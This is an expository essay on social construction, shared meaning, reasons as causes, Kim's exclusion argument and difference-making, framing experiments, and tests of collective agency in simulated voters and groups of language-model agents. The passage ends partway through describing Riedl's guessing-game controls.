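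One status can also be the basis for another. Certain sounds count as an English sentence, saying that sentence in the right circumstances counts as a promise, and some promises count as contracts. A company might come into existence in the same way, when someone signs and files the right forms.

Someone who believes that physics describes a world independent of human opinion can also accept that some facts, such as whether a piece of paper is money, depend on what people do and think. Searle held both views. He argued that construction needs raw material, so a series of things that count as other things must end in something that doesn't depend on the rules, such as ink or sound. Socially constructed facts are still facts, and a person can be wrong about them. A tourist who believes that dollars are worthless in Chicago is mistaken, and can find this out by spending some in a shop.

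The formula doesn't fit every case. The philosopher Barry Smith pointed out that most money is now in bank accounts, where there is no note or coin to be the X. A computer record represents the balance but isn't the money. Searle largely accepted this, and later argued that people can create some statuses just by representing them as existing. The formula is therefore less general, but this isn't a problem for realism about physics, because the computer and the people who rely on it are still part of the physical world.

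### What is constructed, and how

The philosopher Ian Hacking (1999), in *The Social Construction of What?*, thought that people who hear that something is a social construction should ask what exactly somebody is supposed to have constructed before concluding that it isn't real. One of his examples was a book about the social construction of women refugees. Officials, lawyers and campaigners construct the idea of "the woman refugee", as a kind of person with her own forms and procedures, but they don't construct the women themselves.

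An idea about a kind of person can change the people it applies to. A woman who learns what officials expect of a refugee may describe herself accordingly, and the officials may then revise their idea. Hacking called such classifications "interactive" and contrasted them with the classification of quarks, which aren't aware of being classified. He devoted a chapter to child abuse. Adults who learned the modern idea of abuse sometimes came to see their own childhoods differently. The harm to children is real even though the idea of abuse has a history.

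Some constructionists move too quickly from claims about people's ideas of objects to claims about the objects themselves. *Social Construction Revolution in the Making* asks whether the mountains are the same for a young child, an athlete and an old man. The child may see a playground, the athlete a challenge and the old man an obstacle, but the mountains' measured heights would be about the same for all three.

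The philosopher Sally Haslanger distinguished two ways something can be socially constructed. It is causally constructed if social factors helped to cause it, and constitutively constructed if nobody can say what it is without mentioning social factors. Poodles are causally constructed because people bred them, but a biologist could describe a poodle's body without mentioning breeders. Landlords are constitutively constructed because nobody can explain what a landlord is without mentioning property and rent.

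Haslanger applied the second idea to gender. In *Gender and Race* (2000), she proposed defining women and men by the positions people assign them in a social hierarchy, based on bodily features associated with reproduction. Her definition relies on bodies being real, so their reality is no objection to it. A stronger objection is that many people use "woman" for a biological category. Haslanger replied that she was proposing a definition that would help in opposing injustice, not reporting how people use the word. The remaining questions are whether her definition serves this purpose and whether that purpose should determine the definition.

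In *The Construction of Human Kinds* (2016), Mallon asked how a constructed category can explain anything. He starts from common knowledge. Suppose everyone at the washing-machine company believes that night-shift repairers are careless, and everyone knows that the others believe it. Managers give the night shift the oldest tools and the least training. Its repairs get worse, and some of the workers stop trying. The category "night-shift repairer" now predicts bad repairs, although the people who took the job were no different from other repairers when they started. This is an ordinary causal explanation, and the company could test it by giving the night shift better tools.

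Constructionist claims therefore vary in at least three ways.

| Question | Weaker claim | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|
| What do people construct? | their idea of something | the thing itself |
| How does society contribute? | as a cause | as part of what the thing is |
| How far does this extend? | to some facts | to all facts |

A stronger claim may be easier to defend in a particular case. Hardly anyone would deny that society is part of what money is, but a researcher would need a lot of evidence to show that social practices cause a particular illness. Searle's theory, however, rules out the claim that all facts are constructed, because he thinks construction has to start from something that people didn't construct. Gergen avoids that claim by saying that constructionism neither affirms nor denies that things exist, and that no community's description of them has a foundation outside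 the community.

### Does constructionism refute itself?

Suppose a constructionist claims that every true statement is true only by the conventions of some community. A critic can ask whether this claim is itself true only by convention. If it is, people with other conventions can ignore it. If it is not, at least one statement is true regardless of convention, which contradicts the claim.

Gergen agrees that constructionists' criticisms are as much social constructions as anything they criticise, and he doesn't claim that his own theory is true in a way that rival theories aren't. He offers it for what people might do with it. He says that someone who offers a theory on these terms need feel no more insincere than someone who calls a foul ball at a baseball game. In the 1985 article, he also denies that anything goes, because every scientific community has rules about what counts as good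 work, even though these rules have a history and can change.

This reply avoids the contradiction, but it weakens Gergen's challenge to other psychologists. An experimenter who believes in inner mental processes can answer that her community has its own conventions, which suit her purposes. Gergen can invite her to join his discussion, but he can't say she is mistaken. He also supports his view with findings about how other periods and cultures understood childhood or emotion. If those findings are valid only within the community that accepts them, it's unclear why they should worry her.

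Gergen's account of prediction raises a further problem. He allows psychologists to keep predicting suicide rates and votes, and objects only to their adding that their theories are true. But if one theory predicts the votes and another doesn't, even though the same community understands both, the difference must depend on something besides the community's conventions. One needn't call that difference "truth", but it serves much of the purpose people wanted the word for.

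In *Fear of Knowledge* (2006), the philosopher Paul Boghossian raised a related objection. Suppose it is never simply a fact that there were dinosaurs, but only a fact according to a theory we accept. He asked whether it is simply a fact that we accept this theory. If it is, some facts don't depend on a theory. If it isn't, then it is a fact only according to a second theory that we accept the first, and a fact only according to a third that we accept the second, and so on without end. A constructionist might accept this regress, but it's hard to believe that anyone who says there were dinosaurs means something so complicated.

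None of this affects constructionists who make limited claims. Someone can say that money depends on shared practices without claiming that this statement is true only for those who accept it. Berger and Luckmann's cycle, Searle's formula and Mallon's night shift could all be correct in the ordinary sense.

### Why shared meaning doesn't need a group mind

A simple argument for group minds starts from shared meaning. When shareholders vote by raising their arms, the meaning of a raised arm doesn't belong to any one of them, and meanings can exist only in minds, so there must be a mind larger than theirs. Constructionists like Geertz and Taylor deny that meanings can exist only in minds. They place the meaning in the practice of raising arms, counting them, correcting one another's mistakes and acting on the result. Searle does place meaning in minds, but he thinks the shareholders' own minds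 are enough.

The linguistic anthropologist Michael Silverstein (2004) says in *Cultural concepts and the language culture nexus* that cultures are properties of populations and not of individuals. A population doesn't need a mind to have a property that none of its members has. For example, France has a birth rate and French has irregular verbs that no speaker chose, but neither implies that there is a national mind.

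Shared meanings also don't match the boundaries of group minds. The union and the company understand what an offer is in the same way, and they need that understanding to bargain against each other. If a shared meaning were enough for a shared mind, they would have one mind between them. Yet List and Pettit would look for a separate agent on each side, since each side has its own aims and makes its own decisions, while the practice of bargaining has no aims.

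A few scholars go further and hold that reasoning and memory are spread across organisations or cultures, a view Gergen associates with the anthropologist Mary Douglas. Supporting that view takes arguments like those Hutchins gave for his navigation team, about how information passes from one person to another and who corrects the errors. It isn't enough that the sailors all know what a bearing is.

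Group agents may still need shared meanings, even if shared meanings can exist without them. The court in List and Pettit's argument can't reach a verdict unless its members can vote, and an act counts as a vote only within a practice. Likewise, without the practice of promising, the manager's letter could not have committed the company to supplying spare parts, and the customers would have had no grounds for complaint.

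## Whether shared meaning adds anything to a physical explanation

When a customer types a complaint about a broken promise, a physiologist could in principle trace her finger movements back through muscles and nerves to events in her brain. If these physical causes are enough to move her fingers, it is hard to see what the promise adds to the explanation. Norms and group decisions raise the same problem.

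A bank run raises the question for many people at once. Suppose a savings bank has a thousand depositors with £1,000 each. It keeps £200,000 in cash and has lent the rest as mortgages, which are sound but can't be sold in a day. On a normal day, about 20 people close their accounts. One Monday a rumour spreads that the bank is in trouble, and depositors start to expect one another to withdraw their money. Three hundred of them come to close their accounts. The bank pays the first 200, runs out of cash and shuts its doors. The sociologist Robert Merton told a similar story in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), about a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe it is failing.

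An observer could describe the morning of the bank run in purely physical terms, as 300 bodies moving through the streets until a cash drawer was empty. Most people would say there was a panic. Their explanation relies on ideas such as deposit and debt, and on what a queue outside a bank means to someone walking past. It may identify a cause of the bank's closure, or "panic" may only be a short name for all the movements.

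### Understanding and explaining

The German philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey thought the study of human life needed its own method. In an 1894 essay on psychology, he held that people explain nature but understand mental life. A physicist observes separate events and has to guess what connects them. Someone who fears losing her savings and wants to fetch them experiences the fear and the wish as connected, so she doesn't have to guess. Dilthey later also applied the idea of understanding to letters, laws, buildings and other expressions of life that people can interpret long afterwards.

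In *Economy and Society* (1922), the sociologist Max Weber described sociology as a science that interprets social action and thereby causally explains its course and effects. An observer can see that a man is chopping wood, but to explain why, she has to know whether he is earning a wage, stocking up for the winter or working off his anger. Her account must make sense of what he does, and she also needs evidence that such motives tend to produce such conduct. A historian who says that the depositors feared for their savings has met only the first requirement, since they may have come for their Christmas money. To meet the second, she should check whether the queue grew after the rumour started, and what happened in other towns where people heard the same rumour.

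Weber was also a methodological individualist. He held that only individual people act meaningfully, and that sociologists should treat a state or a company as a pattern of such actions. But he added that people have ideas of these bodies and act on those ideas, sometimes with enormous consequences. Depositors' idea of "the bank" can help cause a run whether or not the bank has a mind.

### Are reasons causes?

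By the mid-twentieth century, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein thought that giving a person's reason for acting was not a causal explanation. Donald Davidson argued against them in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963).

Suppose one of the people in the queue, Helen, has heard the rumour but also needs £1,000 for a new boiler. Either reason would make sense of her visit. But she may have gone only because of the rumour, and Davidson challenged his opponents to say what this "because" means if it isn't causal. Which reason she acted on matters in practice, because if she went for the boiler money, a government guarantee of all deposits would not have sent her home.

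Davidson's opponents had objected that a cause must be distinct from its effect, whereas wanting to withdraw money and withdrawing it are connected in meaning. Davidson replied that the connection is between the descriptions of the two events. "The cause of the fire caused the fire" is true because of its wording, but if that cause was a dropped cigarette, the cigarette still started the fire. His opponents had also objected that causes require laws, and that no strict law links rumours to withdrawals. Davidson accepted that some law must cover the two events, but not that it must describe them as rumours and withdrawals. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times* causes a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*, nobody would expect a law that relates the two events by the pages they were reported on.

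Interpretivists, who hold that actions call for interpretation rather than causal laws, can answer that a reason explains an action by showing what the action was. The philosopher A. I. Melden discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal a turn. Saying that he was signalling explains the movement by placing it within the rules of the road, not by pointing to an earlier event. Davidson agreed that reasons redescribe actions in this way. But Helen's visit can be redescribed as getting her money out of a failing bank or as a step towards a new boiler, and redescription alone doesn't settle which reason she acted on. An interpretivist could look at more of her behaviour, such as whether she had rung a plumber. This would usually be good evidence, but it seems to be evidence about what caused her to go.

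Davidson's account also has a gap, which he later pointed out himself. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that letting go would achieve this. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and his belief caused the movement, but he didn't let go for a reason, or even on purpose. Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out how a want and a belief must cause a movement for the person to be acting for a reason. So reasons may well have to be causes, but an explanation that mentions them also depends on how the act fits what the person had in mind. Winch was describing that fit when he wrote about rules, as was Geertz when he wrote about winks.

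### The exclusion argument

Davidson held that each mental event is also a physical event, which is how a law of physics could cover Helen's fear. Critics asked whether her fear then moves her because it is a fear of losing money, or only because of its physical properties. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into an argument. He was concerned with minds and brains, but it works in the same way for the bank:

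1. The panic is not identical to any particular physical state of the town, because many other arrangements of people, nerves and telephone calls would also have been a panic.
2. The panic supervenes on the town's physical state, so there could not have been a difference in the panic without some physical difference.
3. If a physical event such as the bolting of the door has a cause, it has a sufficient physical cause. Philosophers call this the causal closure of the physical world.
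4. If one property is causally sufficient for an effect, no distinct property that supervenes on it also causes that effect. This is the exclusion principle.
5. So the panic didn't cause the bolting of the door.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls this kind of argument the leading objection to nonreductive physicalism, which combines the first two claims with the view that mental states are causes. Careful versions of the exclusion principle make an exception for overdetermination, as when two members of a firing squad each fire a fatal shot. This exception doesn't obviously cover the panic, because we can imagine only one soldier firing, but we can't take away the panic and leave all the panicking people in place.

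In *Causal Issues for Non-Redundant Realism*, Tarnovanu raises a similar objection to group agents, arguing that realists such as List and Pettit have no adequate account of how a group affects the world when the members who constitute it already act. Individualists should be careful with this argument, because Helen's fear supervenes on her neurons just as the panic supervenes on the depositors. An exclusion principle that rules out the panic as a cause therefore rules out her fear too. Moen's point that neurons have no motives of their own may be a reason to prefer explanations in terms of people, but the exclusion principle applies whether or not the parts have motives.

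### A cause should make the difference

List and Menzies (2009), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the fourth premise. In one of their examples, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, a pigeon trained to peck only at red things sees a crimson card and pecks. It pecks because the card is red. The card's being crimson was sufficient for the peck, but calling that the cause would be misleading, because the pigeon would have pecked at a scarlet card too.

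On their definition, the presence of F makes a difference to the presence of G if two conditions hold:

- in every relevantly similar situation where F is present, G is present;
- in every relevantly similar situation where F is absent, G is absent.

The first condition rules out causes that are too vague, and the second those that are too specific. Suppose any dose of a drug of 150 mg or more cures an illness, and a patient recovers after taking exactly 150 mg. "More than 50 mg" fails the first condition, because 100 mg would not have cured her. "Exactly 150 mg" fails the second, because 200 mg would also have cured her. Taking at least 150 mg made the difference.

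They apply this to an experiment in which the neuroscientist Richard Andersen and his colleagues recorded individual neurons in monkeys about to reach for one of eight targets. From the recordings, a computer program predicted the target with 67.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 12.5 per cent for random guessing. The program used average firing rates, and a neuron can reach the same average through many different sequences of firing. If the exact sequence had not occurred, the monkey would probably have had the same intention through another sequence and reached for the same target. The intention therefore made a difference to the reach, but the exact sequence did not, although it was sufficient for the reach.

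The bank panic gives the same result. If the depositors had not expected one another to withdraw, about 20 people would have come and the bank would have stayed open. Given that expectation, far more than 200 would have come on any similar morning. The town's exact physical state fails the second condition, because the bank would have closed even if that state had been slightly different, for example if one man had heard the rumour from his barber instead of his wife. To stop the run, a government could act on the panic directly by guaranteeing deposits, without knowing where any depositor was standing.

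List and Menzies call this downwards exclusion, because the higher-level cause excludes the lower-level one. It sounds odd to say that the exact movements of everyone in the street didn't cause the closure, but this is consistent with the third premise of Kim's argument. That premise requires a sufficient physical cause only in the sense of a sufficient condition, and the exact state of the town is still one.

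Kim would not have accepted the definition. He understood causing as producing an effect, which he took to be more than one thing depending on another. List and Menzies complain that nobody has explained what producing is. If it only means being sufficient whatever the background conditions, then a man who takes contraceptive pills produces his own failure to become pregnant. Kim could answer that the pills produce nothing, whereas the manager's hand pushed the bolt. That seems right about this case, and people do have some grasp of pushing even if they can't define it. Anyone who thinks all causing is like this will regard the panic as a convenient summary of many individual pushes. Their disagreement with List and Menzies is then about causation in general and has little to do with groups.

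### When the reply fails

Not every panic makes a difference. Suppose another bank also has £1 million in deposits, but £600,000 of it belongs to one builder and the rest to 400 people with £1,000 each. The bank keeps £450,000 in cash, which is enough to pay all 400 small depositors in full but not enough to pay the builder. A panic breaks out, the builder happens to hear of it and tries to withdraw his money, and the bank closes.

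If the builder could easily have missed the news, there are similar mornings on which the town panics but the bank stays open. The panic then fails the first condition, and the builder's withdrawal is the cause. This is upwards exclusion, the kind Kim had in mind. Yablo's pigeon would be another example if its trainer had taught it to peck only at crimson things.

In a middle case, the builder follows the bank's affairs so closely that he would have joined the panic on every morning very like the actual one, and would have missed it only if something less likely had happened, such as a trip abroad. Both conditions then hold for the panic, and also for the more specific fact that there was a panic that included the builder, since the bank would have survived if there had been no such panic. List and Menzies prove that a higher-level state and the state that realizes it can both be causes in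 this way. This happens when the higher-level relation is "realization-sensitive", meaning that the effect would disappear if the higher-level state were realized in the nearest alternative way.

All these verdicts depend on which situations count as relevantly similar. List and Menzies accept that this varies by context and discipline. They think people who make causal claims generally expect those claims to hold despite small changes in circumstances. The philosopher David Lewis imagined writing a letter of recommendation that got someone a job. As a result, another applicant moved to a distant city, married there and had descendants, all of whom eventually died. Without the letter, those descendants would not have lived or died, yet hardly anyone would say the letter caused their deaths, because so many small accidents could have prevented this sequence of events.

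This is a reasonable account of how people talk about causes. It means that whether the panic or the builder counts as the cause may depend partly on what the person asking wants to hold fixed. A regulator designing rules for hundreds of banks has little use for one builder's habits, but a journalist writing about this bank will want to interview him.

### Reconciling individualists and holists

List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use the same idea to decide when social scientists need individualist explanations and when they need holist ones. Holists think that states, institutions or cultures matter as well as individuals, either as things that exist or as causes. List and Spiekermann grant that political events result from what individuals think and do, but argue that descriptions of individuals sometimes miss the properties that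 matter. They think social scientists need a holist explanation when a social regularity would persist despite changes in the individuals who realize it. By this standard, the first bank needs an explanation at the level of the panic, and the second needs one about the builder.

Their examples come from ethnic conflicts, social networks and international relations. For instance, whether a rumour reaches most of a town may depend more on how many people each resident talks to than on who the residents are.

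An individualist might think she can accept all this without giving anything up. "Most depositors expected the others to withdraw" is a statement about individuals, even though it doesn't name them. The argument about difference-making shows that a good explanation should leave out irrelevant detail, but not that what remains has to be social. The panic is perhaps too easy a case for her, since a count of frightened people describes it fairly well. The bank's debt to the depositors is harder to describe by counting people, because a debt depends on a legal practice. She would have to describe that practice in terms of what judges, clerks and customers would do, and cover the many different ways they might do it.

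The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* separates two holist claims. The first is that social scientists can't do without holist explanations, and the second is that these explanations don't always need an account of the individuals involved. List and Spiekermann's argument supports the first much more than the second. The panic explains why the bank closed, but to understand why panics close banks, we need to know that it was sensible for Helen to get to the front of the queue before the cash ran out.

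### Two names for one game

Experimenters can't start bank runs at random to study the effect of rumours, but they can change what a situation means to people while keeping the money the same. *The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) did this with American college students and with Israeli pilots and their instructors. The participants played a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The experimenters told some players that it was the Community Game and others that it was the Wall Street Game.

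About two-thirds of the players cooperated when the game was called the Community Game, and about one-third when it was called the Wall Street Game. *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* (Bernold and colleagues, 2023) reports the difference as 34.6 percentage points, for 48 players who played seven rounds in the same pairs. The experimenters also asked people who knew the players to predict how they would behave. The name mattered far more than these judges expected, and a player's reputation did not help predict who would cooperate.

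Later results are mixed. Bernold and her colleagues review a single-round version with 448 players, in which the difference was 18.5 points. Columbus, Münich and Gerpott, in *Playing a different game*, found a difference of 10.7 points between "community" and "stock exchange". But several other experiments found no reliable difference, particularly those that compared a named game with an unnamed one. In one small experiment with 52 players, cooperation was 8.9 points lower in the Community Game than in a "Banker" game. The usual effect of a name is probably smaller than the original figure.

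Bernold and her colleagues also ran an experiment with 188 people in Zurich. In groups of four, each person received 20 points and could put any number of them into a common account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.6 and shared it equally, so a player got back only 0.4 points for each point she put in, while the group as a whole gained. Calling the game the Community Game rather than the Wall Street Game made no clear difference in a single round. Over ten rounds with changing partners, people gave more when it was called the Community Game.

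The word "community" may make people want to cooperate, or it may make them expect others to. In the 448-player experiment, the difference disappeared when one player moved first and the other could see the move. If the word had made people want to cooperate, the difference should have remained, so the result favours expectations. The finding in the title of Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz (2020), *Framing effects in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in the Dictator Game*, also favours expectations, because in a dictator game one person divides some money and doesn't need to guess what the other will do. Columbus and his colleagues propose that names affect how much people think their interests conflict. In the Zurich experiment, both expectations and concern for others predicted what people gave. Concern for others mattered most in the Community Game, and the players on "Wall Street" seemed to disregard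 it.

*Social framing effects in leadership by example* (Cartwright and Drouvelis, 2024) reports the opposite of the original result. Contributions were lowest when the game was called the Community Game and the person who chose first was called the "first mover". First movers gave less under these names, and their followers gave less as a result. In an earlier version of the paper, *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), the effect of the name disappeared once the analysis accounted for what players expected of one another. So the dictionary meaning of a name is not enough to predict its effect, and one also has to find out what the players take it to suggest about each other.

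When a name does have an effect, a description of ink on paper leaves out what matters. Printing the instructions in another typeface would change every mark on the page but presumably not how much people cooperate, while changing a word or two in the name can affect cooperation. In List and Menzies's terms, the meaning of the name makes the difference, rather than the exact shape of the letters. The result is also awkward for an interpretivist who denies that meanings have any part in causal explanation, because conduct changed when the experimenters changed the name.

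An individualist can accept all of this. Each player read a name, formed an expectation about the other player and made a choice. The pairs had no procedure for forming a joint view, and the explanation doesn't require a pair to have thought anything. It does require the players to have learned roughly the same things about Wall Street. Eriksson and Strimling, in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, describe a common view that people build up mental models of situations over their lives and that a name selects one of these models. If so, each model is in one person's head, and what people call a shared meaning is a resemblance between the models.

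### How much is literally shared

The French anthropologist Dan Sperber developed a general theory of this kind in *Explaining Culture* (1996). He distinguished mental representations, which are inside people's brains, from public ones, such as utterances and texts. For example, someone who believes the bank is in trouble tells a neighbour, who forms his own belief and tells somebody else. On this view, a culture consists of representations that have spread widely through a population and lasted, together with what people do and make because of them. Sperber compared the study of culture to epidemiology, which also explains patterns in a population by what happens within and between individuals.

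He himself stressed that the comparison is limited, because a virus mostly copies itself while people seldom copy an idea exactly. They rebuild it from what they heard and what they already know. Someone telling Little Red Riding Hood might forget to say that the hunter rescued the grandmother as well as the girl, and many listeners would put the grandmother back when they retold it. Similarly, "the bank's computer is down" might turn into "the bank has no money", because a threat to one's savings is more memorable than a computer fault. Versions drift towards those that people find easiest to remember and retell.

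Sperber's theory explains how a rumour spreads and why it changes on the way. It is less clear whether it explains what makes a sound a statement about a bank's debts. Following Winch, one could object that a depositor can be wrong about what "insolvent" means, but that a chain of causes from one brain to the next contains only changes, with nothing to make any of them a mistake. Sperber can reply that other speakers correct her, and that their corrections are also public representations with causes and effects, but the objector will then ask what makes those corrections right.

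The American philosopher and sociologist Stephen Turner doubts there is any common object to explain. In *The Social Theory of Practices* (1994), he criticised theorists who treat a practice as a hidden thing inside all its participants, because nobody has shown how the same hidden thing could get from one person into another. People can see only what others do, and they adjust their own habits until the results are acceptable. One depositor may queue quietly because her mother scolded her for pushing, and another because he copies whoever is in front. They behave alike, but their habits have different histories and may work differently inside them. Turner concluded that people have separate habits that produce similar performances, and that they literally share nothing further.

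This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks a culture installs the same program in every head. It is less of a problem for Taylor, who placed the meaning of an offer in the practice of bargaining rather than in matching inner states. Turner could ask where this practice exists apart from the habits of the people who bargain. A defender could reply that it exists only in those habits, and that they make up a practice because of how they work together. Money, for example, circulates even though its users think about it quite differently.

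The variety Turner describes fits List and Menzies's argument rather well. If people with different habits all join a queue when they see one outside a bank, the effect of the queue doesn't depend on how any of them learned what it means. The "shared meaning" of the queue is a pattern across their responses, and it can make a difference without being an object that passes between people.

### What this implies about group minds

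A level of explanation is a way of describing and explaining events, whereas a level of being would be a further layer of things, with an existence or powers that the things below don't provide. People easily confuse the two. Somebody who says that a panic closed the bank is claiming that, among all the descriptions of that morning, this one identifies what made the difference, not that the panic was an additional thing alongside the 300 people in the street.

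A social explanation can therefore be the best one available even when no group has a mind. The panic is a good example, because it had no goals, never checked its judgments against one another, and caused what nearly every depositor wanted to avoid.

The exclusion argument doesn't rule out group agents either, at least for someone who believes that people's own beliefs and wishes cause what they do. A more useful test is whether a group's supposed attitude has effects that don't depend on how its members produced it. Suppose the savings bank's board votes on Monday night to reopen with a limit of £100 per customer. On Tuesday the cashiers pay each customer £100, and they would have done the same if the motion had passed by a different majority or for different reasons. The board's decision therefore causes the payments in List and Menzies's sense. If the cashiers instead rang the chairman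 before every payment and did whatever he wanted, his wishes would be the cause, and the board's decision would explain very little.

The answer can differ for different effects of the same decision. If the motion passed only because one director wanted to protect her own savings, her motives explain the vote, while the board's decision explains what the cashiers did. Even when a group's decision is the cause, the group may not be an agent, since it could make one such decision and never notice that it contradicted the next. Nor does the fact that the board's decisions have effects show whether the bank itself felt any alarm on Monday morning.

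## How to test whether several agents form one

The savings bank's board may have caused its cashiers' payments without being an agent. Testing whether it was one would require varying much more than one vote and rerunning the banking crisis hundreds of times, which is impossible. Researchers can run such tests on simulated voters and groups of AI programs, and some have recently tried to measure whether a group forms one agent. One approach measures how well a single goal fits what the group does, which is a kind of rational unity. Another measures how information is spread across the members, which is closer to cognitive unity, but neither approach measures shared experience.

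### A single goal-seeker in place of many

In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) count a group as one agent when a model that treats it as a single goal-seeker correctly predicts the group's behavior, even after someone intervenes on its members.

Suppose a company has three buyers who order pumps, and the owner offers each a bonus for saving money. A researcher can predict the company's total order by two routes. She can work out what each buyer will do with the bonus and add up their orders. Or she can translate the bonuses into a change in how much "the company" cares about cost, and work out what a single agent with that preference would order. If both routes give the same answer for every intervention that her translation covers, the one-agent model is a causal abstraction of the detailed one. In symbols, the condition is

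τ(outcome of the detailed model after y) = outcome of the simple model after ω(y),

where y is the intervention on the members, ω translates it into an intervention on the group, and τ translates the members' actions into the group's. Where chance is involved, the two sides must have the same probabilities. List and Menzies asked whether one higher-level event made the difference to one effect, whereas this condition applies to a whole model at once.

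The simple model must also contain an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues say that something is an agent with a given goal if, in every situation the model allows, it does one of the things that would best achieve that goal. Anything meets this definition if the goal is constant, meaning that it ranks every outcome equally. Even a parked van would count as a perfectly rational agent with a constant goal. Nothing the van did could contradict this description, so we can't use it to predict what the van will do.

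They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its rule for acting changes with its circumstances. A sprung door follows the same rule whether or not shutting keeps the heat in, whereas a person who shuts a door to keep warm would stop if shutting it made the room colder. This requirement excludes the van and the door, but it applies only to behaviour, not to the goal, so something whose rule changed haphazardly would still pass with a constant goal. Good evidence of agency also requires a goal that rules out some of what the group could have done.

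Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a system in which neither part has the goal of the whole. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, a common design combines an "actor" with a "critic". In a robot vacuum built this way, with dust as its reward, the critic predicts how much dust each room will yield, and its only goal is to be accurate. The actor picks the room with the highest prediction. If the kitchen has seven grams of dust and the hall has three, an accurate critic predicts those amounts and the actor picks the kitchen. If someone moves the dust from the kitchen to the hall, the predictions change and the actor picks the hall. A single agent that wanted dust would choose the same rooms. Jørgensen and colleagues prove this for a system that makes one decision and has an accurate critic.

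The proof covers changes to the robot's surroundings and actions, but not to the critic, which the one-agent model leaves out. If someone changed the critic to overrate the hall, the robot would go to the hall, but the one-agent model would still predict that it would go to the kitchen.

Sharing a goal doesn't make two agents one either. Say José and Marta have lost each other in town and both want to meet, preferably at the bakery but otherwise at the bank. If each expects the other to go to the bank, each does best by going there too. A single agent in charge of both bodies would always send them to the bakery. Jørgensen and colleagues give a game with this structure, in which the one-agent model fails because the two players can settle on the worse option. The model works if each player assumes the other will adapt to their choice. So whether two agents count as one can depend on how they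 reason about each other as well as on what they want.

### Five countries and a thousand citizens

Jørgensen and colleagues then simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's satisfaction is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is her own country's pollution and Q is the total for all five countries. The first term is what she gains from pollution, perhaps through industry, the second is a cost that grows faster than the gain, and the third is the harm from the world total. The numbers a, b and d differ from citizen to citizen. The researchers intervened by lowering a, as a tax or a campaign might.

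In the simple model, each country is an agent with a formula of the same kind and its own A, B and D. When every country does the best it can given what the others do, each one pollutes at the level

q = A/2B − (D/B)Q.

The researchers trained a neural network on 1,000 sample interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, then tested it on another 500 interventions. They compared it with a baseline that always predicted the pollution levels from before the intervention, or their average where these depended on chance.

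| Voting method | Error, countries as agents | Error, baseline | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences and the country picks the level with the greatest total satisfaction. Payments give citizens a reason to report honestly. For example, if a factory owner would gain £30 from a higher level and everyone else would lose £20 between them, the higher level wins and she pays £20. If she would gain only £10, she could still win by claiming £30, but she would pay £20 for something worth £10 to her. Moen complained that realists hadn't shown how to make a group's members honest. In this model the payments give them that incentive, though Jørgensen and colleagues call the system unrealistic.

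The sum of the citizens' formulas is a formula of the same kind, so under this method each country chooses exactly as a single agent would. The remaining error must come from the network having learned the translation imperfectly.

Under median voting, a country adopts the middle value of its citizens' preferred levels. The citizen in the middle has a consistent goal, but a tax may put someone else in the middle, so a single fixed goal may not fit the country exactly. The smallest country has 99 citizens, and those ranked next to the middle citizen usually want almost the same level, which probably explains why the errors stay small.

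Under a random dictator, one citizen drawn by lot decides for each country. The outcome then depends heavily on the draw, which nobody can predict from the citizens' preferences. Even the baseline's error is almost four times as large as under the other methods. But each country pursues one person's goal with perfect consistency until the next draw, when its goal may change. A simple model that treated each country's goal as random might have predicted the range of outcomes better.

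The figure of 95.0% doesn't mean that a country is 95 per cent of an agent. The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that the intervention changes nothing. A model of all the citizens would have made no errors under the first two methods, because such a model generated the data. The network also received the change in every citizen's preferences, so the simple model still used information about individuals. The simulation, which Jørgensen and colleagues offer as a proof of concept, shows that the same thousand people can be easy or hard to model as five agents, depending on how they vote.

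### Synergy in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looks for unity in how a group's members carry information. His subjects are large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which generate text in response to a written prompt. Each player in his experiments is a separate instance, meaning one running copy of a model with its own context and task. (Riedl also led the 2021 analysis of collective intelligence in human groups.)

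He measures synergy, which is information that several things provide together but not separately. Suppose two coins are tossed and a lamp is switched on if they match. You can't learn anything about the lamp from one coin, but you can work out whether it is on from both, so the pair carries one bit of synergy. Two thermometers in the same room are redundant, because either gives roughly the same information as both. A group has synergy if its members' present actions jointly predict what happens next better than their separate contributions can account for.

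In the game, ten agents each pick a number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't communicate, don't know how many players there are, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If the target is 103 and everyone picks 10, the total is 100. If everyone then moves up to 11, the total is 110. A group whose members all reason alike can alternate between these totals forever. To win, seven agents could stay at 10 while three move to 11.

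Riedl tested three prompts, each on 200 groups of agents running GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in 2025. The first gave only the rules and a suggested search strategy. The second also gave each agent a persona, such as a Serbian engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

He needed controls because agents can look coordinated when they are only reacting to the same feedback. In one, he swapped the agents' guesses within each round, which kept the total but destroyed any lasting roles. In another, he shuffled short blocks of rounds, which disrupted the way one round led to the next. He also compared the groups with simulated players who all followed the same simple search, so they could generally win only if the target was divisible by the number of players.

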